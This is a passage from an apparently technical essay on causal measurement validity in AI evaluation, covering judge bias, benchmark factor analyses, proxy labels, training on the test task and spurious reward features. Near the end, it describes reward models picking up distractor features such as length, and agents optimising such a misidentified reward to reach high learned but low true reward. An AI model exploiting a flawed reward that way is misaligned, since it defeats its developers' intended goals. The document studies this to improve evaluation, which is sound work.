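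Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes. Under this definition, a public mathematics benchmark doesn't measure the quality of legal advice if the two correlate only because general ability causes both, even if the correlation is 0.8. A judge's score measures correctness if answers score higher because they are correct. The safety index doesn't measure anything beyond its components, since it has no effect on them.

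If validity required only correlation, a test would count as a weak measure of nearly everything, because most scores correlate at least a little with most other things. The causal definition avoids this problem, but it still counts a score as valid for any attribute that causes some of its variation, however little. Suppose a judge's score is 0.1T + 0.995S, where correctness T and style S are independent and each has standard deviation 1. Correctness accounts for only 1% of the variation in the score, but under this definition the score is valid for both correctness and style.

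Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, wanted researchers to estimate the degree of validity, or at least put upper and lower bounds on it. In their example, a proposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variation does not reflect creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity tentatively suggests that at least 36% does reflect it. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%. A team could calculate a similar upper bound for its judge from the correlation between score and length, if length is unrelated to correctness.

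A harder objection to the causal definition is that it requires the attribute to exist. This is easy to believe of correctness in arithmetic, but "helpfulness" may be a convenient word for several unrelated qualities, and if so, no score can be valid for it. Borsboom and colleagues could accept that consequence, and I think they would be right to, because a team that finds it has no single target should measure the separate qualities. But the definition supplies no method for finding out whether an attribute exists and has effects, so the team will need evidence of the sort that Cronbach and Meehl collect.

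The causal reading has another limit that matters for training. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a model of differences between people does not support causal conclusions about processes within one person. Similarly, an analyst who compares fifty language models and finds a common mathematical ability has explained differences between those models, but has not shown that any one of them will improve along the same dimension during training. To claim that, the analyst needs a model of how training changes that system.

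### What correlations can identify

In a reflective model with one factor, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Suppose the analyst doesn't know the loadings of the three mathematics benchmarks and observes only that algebra and geometry correlate at 0.72, algebra and probability at 0.63, and geometry and probability at 0.56. Writing a, g and p for the loadings gives

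a × g = 0.72

a × p = 0.63

g × p = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so a = 0.9. Then g = 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and p = 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. Reversing all three signs also solves the equations, but this only reverses the direction of the factor's scale. The analyst has now recovered how strongly the unobserved ability affects each benchmark.

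This assumes there is only one factor, which three indicators can hardly test. Their three correlations determine the three loadings, so the model nearly always fits perfectly. Only extreme patterns of correlations rule it out. With correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, a² would be 1.28, and the rest of that indicator's variance would have to be negative.

The same three correlations also fit graphs that have no latent variable at all. Perhaps skill in algebra directly improves geometry, and both improve probability:

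geometry = 0.72 × algebra + noise

probability = 0.47 × algebra + 0.22 × geometry + noise

These equations reproduce 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 up to rounding. In this graph, raising the algebra result by 1 raises the geometry and probability results by 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. In the one-factor graph, raising the algebra result through e₁ changes neither.

A fourth benchmark makes the one-factor model testable. Let number theory have a loading of 0.6, so that it correlates at 0.54 with algebra, 0.48 with geometry and 0.42 with probability. There are now six correlations and only four loadings, so the correlations have to satisfy two extra conditions. Split the four benchmarks into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs. There are three ways to do this, and each product contains all four loadings once, so the products must be equal:

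(algebra, geometry) × (probability, number theory) = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

(algebra, probability) × (geometry, number theory) = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

(algebra, number theory) × (geometry, probability) = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

These equalities are the tetrad constraints. Suppose that a language model grades probability and number theory and scores longer answers higher, while the other two are graded against an answer key. The shared length bias might raise the correlation between probability and number theory from 0.42 to 0.62. The first product becomes 0.4464 and the others stay at 0.3024. The analyst can reject a single factor and narrow the source of the violation to either the correlation between probability and number theory or the one between algebra and geometry. With real data the products will differ a little by chance, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide whether the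 gap is too large to be due to chance.

But a model that passes this test can still have the wrong factor. Suppose the same language model grades all four benchmarks, and their shared factor is F = 0.8T + 0.6S, a mixture of correctness (T) and style (S). Every tetrad constraint holds exactly, and the loadings are the same as before. The model fits perfectly, but the factor an analyst might call "mathematical ability" correlates only 0.8 with correctness. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not help, since style would affect the grader's scores on those too.

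Cronbach and Meehl describe how the interpretation of a factor can change several times. A psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate and yield a large first factor, while reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch do not belong to it. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words, and then finds that low scorers express themselves badly and misread complicated instructions, which supports this interpretation. But a block-design puzzle, with instructions given in mime, also depends strongly on the factor, which casts doubt on the purely verbal interpretation. The correlations among the original parts never changed, so they could not settle what the factor was. Factor analyses of benchmark scores have the same limitation, and a new kind of test is often more informative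 than a better fit to the old ones.

### "Value" at Twitter

An analyst can also give a latent variable its meaning by using outside information about one indicator. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) does this with data from millions of Twitter users. Recommendation systems usually optimise a weighted sum of clicks, replies and other engagement. But people also reply out of anger and watch videos out of temptation. Milli and colleagues wanted to replace the weighted sum with the probability that the user values an item, given everything the user did with it.

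They studied notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system chose to send, such as a message that several accounts had just liked a tweet. The latent variable V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 otherwise. A user can open the notification from the phone's home screen, or see it in a tab inside the app and click on it. After that the user can favourite, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link, watch a video or linger. The causal graph has arrows from opening and clicking to these later actions, and from V to every behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, since people have many other reasons to look there.

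The anchor is a behaviour whose relation to value the analyst claims to know in advance. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, so Pr(V = 1 | pressed) = 0.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, users value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of all notifications. Since they never press it on a notification they value, they press it on 4% of those they don't. Among notifications whose tweet the user favourited, the rate is only 0.2%. If favouriting is related to the button only through value, then 0.2 / 4 = 5% of the favourited notifications were not valued and 95% were. A behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of value when users press the button less often on the notifications where it occurs.

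The anchor must satisfy three conditions for the full method to work. First, whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button must differ between valued and unvalued notifications. Otherwise the equations have no unique solution. Second, pressing the button must not affect the other behaviours in the graph, which is plausible for something users tend to do last. Third, once a user has pressed the button, the other direct causes of the press must give no further information about value. A press must be equally good evidence that the user did not want the notification whether or not they opened it first.

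These conditions would be hard to meet for an AI assistant. A developer might choose "the user reported this answer as wrong" as an anchor for incorrectness. But if users never notice a certain kind of confident error, they report those answers no more often than correct ones, so the anchor is insensitive to incorrectness in the cases that worry the developer.

The method needs a few other inputs. Milli and colleagues took the frequencies of observed behaviour from three days of data. They set the overall share of valued notifications to one half, which they say only rescales the results. To estimate how often users click and open notifications that they do or don't value, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that the two sets differed only in value. This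 comparison is the weakest step, and they call it a heuristic. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks by other means, the comparison would count some of those clicks as signs of value.

Milli and colleagues then fitted three versions of the graph. The table shows some of their estimates of the probability that a user valued the notification, before they limited them to the range 0 to 1.

| Behaviour | Behaviours independent given value | No arrows from clicking and opening to the button | Full graph |
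|---|---|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourited | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Negative probabilities are a sign that the assumptions are false. In the invented example, if users pressed the button 5% of the time after some behaviour, this would imply that 5 / 4 = 125% of those notifications were unwanted and −25% were valued.

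In the second version, most behaviours lowered the probability of value below one half. Milli and colleagues traced this to users who click on a notification to find out what it is and then press the button. If 2.4% of clicks are followed by a button press, dividing by 4% suggests that 60% of the clicked notifications were unwanted. But if people who click on an unwanted notification press the button 6% of the time, because they now know what it is, only 40% were unwanted. Adding arrows from clicking and opening to the button allows for this, and every behaviour except opting out then raises the probability of value. The full graph also gave sensible results for combinations of behaviours. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value after a user opened a notification from the home screen (0.906) and weaker evidence after a click inside the app (0.641), where the user was already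 active.

The result shows how much one missing arrow can matter, but it is weaker evidence that the model measures value. Milli and colleagues added the arrows after seeing results they found implausible, then judged the final graph by whether its results were plausible. They recognise that validation has to go further, for instance by surveying users about what they value, or by checking whether more people complain or leave once the measure guides recommendations. It is also unclear what "value" now means. Someone who quotes tweets to mock them may be furious at every notification and still not want fewer, and the anchor counts that person's notifications as valued.

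*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses outside information differently. It considers a reported quantity, such as a county's losses in a disaster, that depends on both the real damage and local reporting habits. The method requires additional measurements, such as sensor readings, that depend on the damage but not on the habits. One neural network first estimates the damage from these clean measurements, and another then infers where reporting is biased. Comparing biased and unbiased reports for similar damage gives the size of the bias. For a judge that overrates polished code, test results could serve as the clean measurement. If polished and plain programs with similar test results averaged scores of 7.2 and 6.1, the judge's bias would be about 1.1 points. But the scores alone cannot establish that the clean measurement is clean. The paper's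 formal argument also assumes that the latent variables have already been recovered, and recovering them is much of the difficulty.

### Health-care cost and medical need

Proxies cause further problems when people act on them and the action changes the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram for tools that predict an outcome to support a human decision. Y* is the unobserved target and Y is the observed proxy. X is the set of recorded facts that the tool uses (covariates), and Z is information that only the human has, such as what a patient says in the consulting room. X influences the tool's prediction, X and Z both influence the human's judgement, and the prediction and judgement together make up the decision D. The decision may then affect both Y* and Y. The lines between X or Z and the outcomes have no fixed direction, because a disease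 can cause a test result in one setting and a recorded habit can cause the disease in another.

Guerdan and colleagues give medical need as one example of Y*, with the cost of a patient's care as Y. They report that a 2019 study of this case by Obermeyer and others found that a poor choice of label had introduced racial disparities in access to health resources.

This can happen with a proxy that looks excellent, as an invented example shows. Need is measured by the number of chronic conditions a patient has, which averages three and follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. Half of the patients have good access to care and cost $1,000 a year per condition. The other half have poor access and cost $750 a year per condition, because they see doctors less often. Both halves have the same distribution of need. The correlation between cost and need across all patients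 is then 0.96.

A hospital offers extra help to every patient whose care costs at least $5,000. Patients with good access to care qualify with five conditions, while patients with poor access qualify only with seven. About 18.5% of patients with good access qualify, compared with 3.4% of those with poor access, so patients with poor access get only 15% of the places although both groups have the same need. Cost is a valid measure of need under the definition of Borsboom and colleagues because need causes cost, but access also affects cost.

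Guerdan and colleagues call this first bias outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between Y* and Y. Better prediction doesn't remove it. They recommend a thought experiment by Chouldechova and others called the Oracle Test, which involves imagining a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of cost would still give patients with poor access 15% of the places. Guerdan and colleagues therefore separate the measurement model, which relates the proxy to the target, from the prediction model, which estimates the result from X. Held-out data can test the prediction model, but it can't test the measurement model in the same way, because it doesn't contain Y*. Five of the methods they review for combining human and machine decisions assume that Y* = Y.

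In the invented case, a better measurement model would divide cost by $1,000 for patients with good access and by $750 for the others. Cost records alone can't supply the $750 figure, because lower spending could equally mean that these patients are healthier. One remedy is to compare the proxy with other outcomes that experts connect to the target. Among patients whose care cost $3,000, those with good access have three conditions and those with poor access have four, a gap that the correlation of 0.96 doesn't show. This comparison can also fall short if the hospital counts only diagnosed conditions. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count, like cost, would understate how sick they are.

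The other four biases arise only when the decision affects the outcome:

- Intervention effects occur because earlier decisions changed the outcomes in the records. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs while improving health. A patient whom the programme kept well may look like someone who never needed it, so a tool trained on such records can underestimate the risk of the people who would benefit most.
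- Selective labels are outcomes that the records contain under one decision only. The hospital sees how an enrolled patient fared with help, and never how the same patient would have fared without it.
- Selection bias occurs when X or Z influenced past decisions. If doctors rarely enrolled patients from one district, the records contain few examples of how such patients respond, and predictions for them will be worse.
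- Confounding is a problem here when the records leave out a common cause of the decision and the outcome. If doctors enrolled patients who looked frail, and frail patients did worse anyway, the programme can appear harmful.

When human raters label stored comments as toxic or harmless, the tool's decision does not change the target it predicts, so only measurement error arises. An expert's verdict on an assistant's stored answer is similar. But if the target is whether a patient recovers after following the assistant's advice, all five biases are possible. Guerdan and colleagues exclude text generation and reinforcement learning from the scope of their diagram. To use it for training an assistant, a developer would have to add the policy as a variable, with an arrow to the answers.

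## Correlational studies: what agreement between scores shows

A reported correlation between a proxy and its target may come from comparing answers to one prompt, different prompts, different models, or different changes to one model. These comparisons can give very different coefficients and inform different decisions.

| Level | One data point | What the correlation helps a team predict |
|---|---|---|
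| Answers to one prompt | A single answer | Whether the highest-scoring of sixteen answers is better than a random one |
| Prompts | The average over many answers to one prompt | Which kinds of question the assistant handles badly |
| Models | A model's average over many prompts | Whether the model that leads on the proxy is also good on the target |
| Changes | The before-and-after difference from one change | Whether the next change that raises the proxy will raise the target |

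### One level high, another at zero

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. The judge can tell easy questions from hard ones but can't check answers. Its scores average 8 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones, and style moves individual scores around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Over all answers, score and correctness correlate at 0.72. If the team averages both over many answers to each question, the correlation across questions is close to 1. Among the answers to any one question, the correlation is zero, so the highest-scoring of sixteen answers is no more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

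Conversely, a reward model could rank the answers to each prompt perfectly while its average reward for each prompt was no guide to which prompts got good answers. The formula that predicts raters' choices depends only on r(A) − r(B), the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of those differences, so the raters' choices don't determine how rewards compare across prompts.

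Across models, general capability C can produce a high correlation without any link between the proxy and the target. Let

benchmark = 0.95C + 0.31e₁

target = 0.95C + 0.31e₂

where all the variables are standardised and C, e₁ and e₂ are independent. The correlation is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Among models with the same C, only e₁ and e₂ vary, so the correlation is zero. A customer who chooses among the leading models of a given month is somewhere in between. If C varies only 0.3 times as much among those models as in the full set, the correlation among them is about 0.45.

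Suppose a team makes twenty changes to one model, such as new system prompts or extra training data, and records how much each change moves the benchmark and the target. If the changes act on e₁ and e₂ separately and leave C unchanged, the two sets of effects don't correlate, even though the benchmark and the target correlate at 0.90 across models. Conversely, if firms grade their own models with judges of very different strictness, comparing scores between firms is nearly useless, but every change within a firm may still move score and target together. Researchers who run online experiments often check proxies by comparing the effects of changes, and *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that good decisions depended more on whether the proxy got the direction of an effect right than on the size of the correlation.

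Some proxies correlate poorly from the start. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) reviews comparisons between automatic scores and human ratings of AI-written explanations. Most of these comparisons use Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and so doesn't require a straight-line relation. In one crowdsourced study of answers to questions about images, the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. In another comparison, the best of eleven reached 0.39, although two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

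### General capability as a common cause

The 0.95 loadings are invented, but factor analyses of real benchmark scores often find one dominant factor. An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three factors, each accounting for a substantial share of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. Under a one-factor model, any two of these benchmarks therefore correlate at about 0.58 or more, so almost any pair would appear to be proxies for each other in a comparison across models.

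Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far this common factor also explains scores on safety benchmarks. They standardised the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and combined them into one weighted sum, the first principal component. It accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score, then correlated capability scores with scores on each safety benchmark, again using Spearman's method.

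For the chat models, the correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two anonymous models. At the time, many researchers treated both as measures of alignment with human preferences. The correlations with training computation were nearly the same, at 0.798 and 0.615. Ren and colleagues concluded that a laboratory could make a model larger and advertise the resulting score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

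They compared these figures with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 0.675. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look more like capability benchmarks than they are, because a score usually correlates better with a weighted sum of twelve benchmarks than with any single one. If the component captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is clearly further away. The sample is also only 26 models, so a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, even when models from the same family are treated as independent.

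Ren and colleagues take a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability to mean that the benchmark is probably measuring capability. But capability may also make models safer, and they point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. In that case, the benchmark could measure safety well and still correlate with capability at 0.8. Under either causal graph, they are right that a higher safety score doesn't show that a safety technique worked unless the model also scores higher than others of the same capability. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. A benchmark that returned random numbers would be uncorrelated with capability.

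Later work looked at what the dominant factor is. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. The 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, had an average rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each subtask's score from the model's parameter count. When Kearns correlated what the curves left unexplained, the average fell to 0.48. Differences in size therefore account for some of the agreement between subtasks, but most of it remains.

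In a standard linear factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. Kearns considers this factor largely a proxy for size and proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. In that model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns also transformed the scores to straighten the S-shaped relation, and a model that kept the transformation but left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore seems to have done more than the arrow from size to split the dominant factor. When predicting scores on a subtask left out of the analysis, Kearns's proposed model had a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

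Controlling for size is also a weak substitute for controlling for capability, because models of the same size can differ greatly in training data quality. Suppose the benchmark and the target again depend on C with loadings of 0.95, and size correlates with C at 0.7. Holding size fixed reduces the correlation between benchmark and target only from 0.90 to 0.83. An analyst who controlled for size might take the remaining correlation as evidence of a direct link, although there is none in this example.

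### Training on the test task

Models can also score higher because their developers prepared them for a kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. A developer might add question-and-answer data to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Neither practice requires leaked test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider either to be malpractice.

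One study evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. Developers appeared to have learned to get more out of the same computation.

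Developers rarely publish their training data, which makes it hard to find models that trained equally on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same further training before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap between newer and older models was half a percentage point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

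In their causal graph, a model's training date affects both the computation spent on it and the amount of task training. Computation may also affect task training, and all three affect the benchmark score. The extra training is an intervention that sets task training to the same level for every model. Any advantage of newer models that survives must have reached the score by another route, and any advantage that disappears went through task training. They estimated the two parts separately, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

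| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage through task training | Advantage by other routes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.1 (1.8) | −0.4 (0.9) |
| GSM8K | 16.8 (3.2) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The standard error in the last cell is large enough that the data are compatible with a real six-point improvement on GSM8K.

In this graph, task training is a mediator between a model's date and its score. It becomes a source of confounding when someone attributes newer models' higher scores to a better architecture or cleaner data, because the same developers chose the architecture, the data and the amount of task training.

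The adjustment depends on saturation, meaning that further task training eventually stops helping. Without saturation, a model with a head start would keep its lead after every model received the same extra training. The older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the extra training was sufficient. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also assume that task training at the end has much the same effect as task training mixed in earlier.

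They tested the adjustment by creating the problem on purpose. They trained copies of the older models on the task and left the originals alone, which produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than those between the older and newer models. When they then trained both groups further on the task, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

Another test changed the format of the questions. The standard software scores the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks by the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell below one point. The newer models were apparently better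 at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily contain more knowledge.

This also affects the factor analyses. If some developers train heavily on multiple-choice questions and others don't, that difference will affect scores on every multiple-choice benchmark, and the analysis will count some of the resulting shared variation as general capability. The training may not improve a target such as the quality of legal advice at all.

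A firm that will train a model further for its own task should prefer the adjusted score, while someone who will use the model without further training may care about the preparation it has already had. Outsiders can make the adjustment only if the developer lets them train the model.

### Inferring arrows from a leaderboard

Factor analysis finds common causes but doesn't show whether one capability improves another. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such effects from scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They treated the base model as a confounder, since a stronger base can raise every score, and so compared models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base. The four bases were two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each and two Qwen-2.5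 models with 7 and 14 billion.

Two hypotheses justify drawing the causal arrows. First, among models fine-tuned from the same base model, each latent capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities that cause it, plus its own independent source. These weights may differ between base models. Second, each benchmark score is a linear mixture of the latent capabilities, and the mixture is the same for all base models.

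Within each base, Jin and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources. It requires sources that aren't normally distributed, and this lets it distinguish causal graphs that would fit jointly normal data equally well. Their algorithm then tries every ordering of the sources and keeps the one under which the four bases come closest to sharing a single mixture. The result is three capabilities in causal order: general reasoning, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. Jin and colleagues named the capabilities by checking which benchmarks each one correlated with.

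Even if both hypotheses are true, the data don't fully determine the capabilities. Suppose one point of general reasoning adds 0.5 to instruction following among models built on one base and 0.2 among models built on another. The analyst could redefine instruction following by subtracting 0.2 times general reasoning. The effects would then be 0.3 and 0, which removes the arrow from general reasoning to instruction following for the second base. With the other weights adjusted to match, the new model fits every score equally well. Jin and colleagues prove that their method finds the right class of equivalent models, but that class contains all such redefinitions.

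The first hypothesis requires the sources for instruction following and mathematics to be independent, which is also doubtful for a public leaderboard. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to rank well may add instruction data and maths problems in the same run, and this recipe would be a common cause of both sources. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the second and third capabilities stayed much the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. They conclude that the arrow from reasoning to instruction following is more sensitive to the choice of base models than the arrow from instruction following to mathematics.

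Jin and colleagues also tested the second arrow by intervening. Training three of the base models on roughly 500 instruction-following examples noticeably raised their scores on the hardest maths problems. That supports an arrow from instruction following to the maths score, but not necessarily to mathematical ability. Jin and colleagues suggest that some maths gains after fine-tuning come from following instructions better, for instance when a model already had the right answer but gave it in a form the grader rejected.

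### Whether agreement with human labels is enough

Many developers would say that if a proxy correlates with human labels, there is no need to separate the quality of interest from everything else that affects the proxy. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers this objection in social science, where researchers measure qualities such as novelty or bias from numerical representations of text.

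They reply that a correlation of 0.7 can come entirely from a confounder. Their example is a toxicity classifier that agrees with human raters because both flag African American English as toxic. They want researchers to show that a score changes when the quality of interest changes, but not when only the confounder changes.

More labels would not solve one problem in the example. Suppose toxicity and dialect are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The raters' label is 0.6 × toxicity + 0.8 × dialect, and the classifier's score is 0.875 × dialect plus independent noise, scaled so that the score also has a standard deviation of 1. The score then correlates with the label at 0.7 (0.8 × 0.875) but doesn't correlate with toxicity at all. The objection applies only if the labels are close to the target, and the label here was never an oracle label.

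When they are, the objection is right about monitoring. In the earlier graph of the assistant, longer answers are more often wrong only because hard questions cause both long answers and errors. A team could still use a rise in average length as a simple alarm, or send the longest answers to a specialist first, and both uses would work. They would stop working if an update made the assistant wordier on every question, or if developers began to penalise length to make answers more correct.

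Monitoring an average also requires more than a correlation, because a judge that rates every answer two points too high has the same correlation with correctness as one that doesn't. *proxymate* (2026), which presents software for checking and correcting proxies, warns that estimates from a strongly correlated proxy can be systematically biased. A constant bias is acceptable if a team only wants to notice a drop, but not if it promises customers 90% correct answers.

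Li and colleagues have the better argument for any use that involves changing the system, but their proposed statistical test is less decisive than the principle behind it. The researcher first measures how well nuisance features such as length and topic predict the proxy, then checks whether adding the proxy to those features improves the prediction of human labels. Li and colleagues tried this on a proxy for gratitude in online comments. Length and style predicted only 2% of the variation in the proxy, but a summary of the words in each comment, meant to represent topic, predicted 78%. Adding the proxy to the nuisance features slightly improved the prediction of human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

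Li and colleagues treat 78% as a sign that nuisance features can largely reproduce the proxy. But comments that express gratitude tend to contain the word "thanks", so a summary of a comment's words will partly record gratitude as well as topic. Some of what the test counts as topic may therefore be gratitude. The regression can't show whether a feature is a nuisance or part of the target, because that is a claim about the causal graph that the researcher has to bring to the data.

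Such tests are rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose text-based measures of social concepts. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measure was stable or reliable, but none fully ruled out that the measure was tracking nuisance features.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

Suppose a team could observe general capability C directly, along with skill on a benchmark's problems B and the quality of legal advice T. All three correlate, but among equally capable models B and T are independent. At least three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

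B ← C → T

B → C → T

B ← C ← T

In the first graph, general capability (C) improves both the benchmark score (B) and legal advice (T). In the second, practice on the benchmark's problems builds general capability, which improves legal advice. In the third, learning to give good legal advice builds general capability, which improves the benchmark score. With effects of 0.95 along each arrow, all three graphs give a correlation of 0.90 between B and T, which falls to zero when C is held fixed. Raising B by one point raises T by 0.90 in the second graph but does not change T in the other two.

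Observational data can rule out some graphs. If B and T both caused C and had no other connection, they would be independent across the full set of models and correlated among equally capable ones, which is the reverse of the observed pattern. But if the team suspects that benchmark skill also affects legal advice directly, the graph needs an arrow between every pair of variables and no longer implies any independence to test. All six possible causal orders of the three variables then fit the data.

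Extra assumptions can sometimes distinguish between causal graphs that fit the correlations equally well. For example, a model's score cannot have influenced data its developers collected a year earlier, and Jin and colleagues obtained their causal order by assuming non-normal sources and a shared mixture. Each assumption needs its own defence. A team can test more directly whether practice on the benchmark improves legal advice by giving some models the practice, withholding it from otherwise identical ones, and having lawyers grade the advice from both.

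## Controlled changes: altering one cause of a score at a time

Training whole models on a benchmark to test a single arrow is expensive. If the suspected cause of a high score is an attribute of the answer, such as its length, a team can edit the answer instead. The team changes only that attribute, keeps the target fixed, and has the judge score both versions. The average difference in score is the attribute's causal effect. In the invented equation P = 3 + 4T + 0.5L + U, padding a correct answer from 200 words to 600 leaves T at 1 and raises the score by 2 points.

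A judge is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if edits that change only that attribute never change its score. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) requires this of a reward model for all spurious features. Invariance alone is not enough for a good judge, since one that gives every answer a 5 is invariant to everything. The team also needs edits that put an error into a correct answer without changing its length or tone, and these should lower the score.

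A score can be invariant to length and still correlate with it. When hard questions cause both long answers and errors, a judge that responds only to correctness gives long answers lower scores on average, even though padding any one answer would not change its score.

### How a reward model learns the wrong attribute

In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin, which is always to the right during training. An agent that has learned to run right does as well as one that has learned to get the coin, until someone moves the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites this case and uses the term "reward confusion" for similar mistakes when a model learns a reward from preferences.

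*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of reward misidentification. They found that it got worse when the data contained distractor features that don't cause the preference, when the stated preferences contained errors, and when the reward model's input covered only part of the situation. Agents that optimised a wrongly learned reward reached situations that were unlike the reward model's training data and had a high learned reward but a low true reward.

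Preference data for language models contain many distractors. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used about 700,000 pairs of answers, and the preferred answer was longer in around 60% of them. A reward model could get those pairs right by counting words, without using the question. The paper also shows that it isn't always possible to tell from the data whether this has happened. If quality and length were perfectly correlated, a model in which only quality drives preference would fit the raters' choices exactly as well as a model in which both do.

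### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a naive method of measuring a length effect, which subtracts the average reward of short answers from that of long ones. The difference also includes the effects of everything else that goes with length in the data. Having a language model rewrite each answer to change only its length is an improvement, but these rewrites rarely leave everything else the same.

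One example from Reber and colleagues is a film review that begins with a vowel and has about 30% of its words misspelled. A reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. The spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is the plausible answer.

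To see why this works, write the reward as a(W) + b(E), where W is the attribute (1 or 0) and E is everything else the rewriter might alter. For an answer that starts with W = 1, the two comparisons give

single rewrite: a(1) − a(0) + b(original) − b(first rewrite)

double rewrite: a(1) − a(0) + b(second rewrite) − b(first rewrite)

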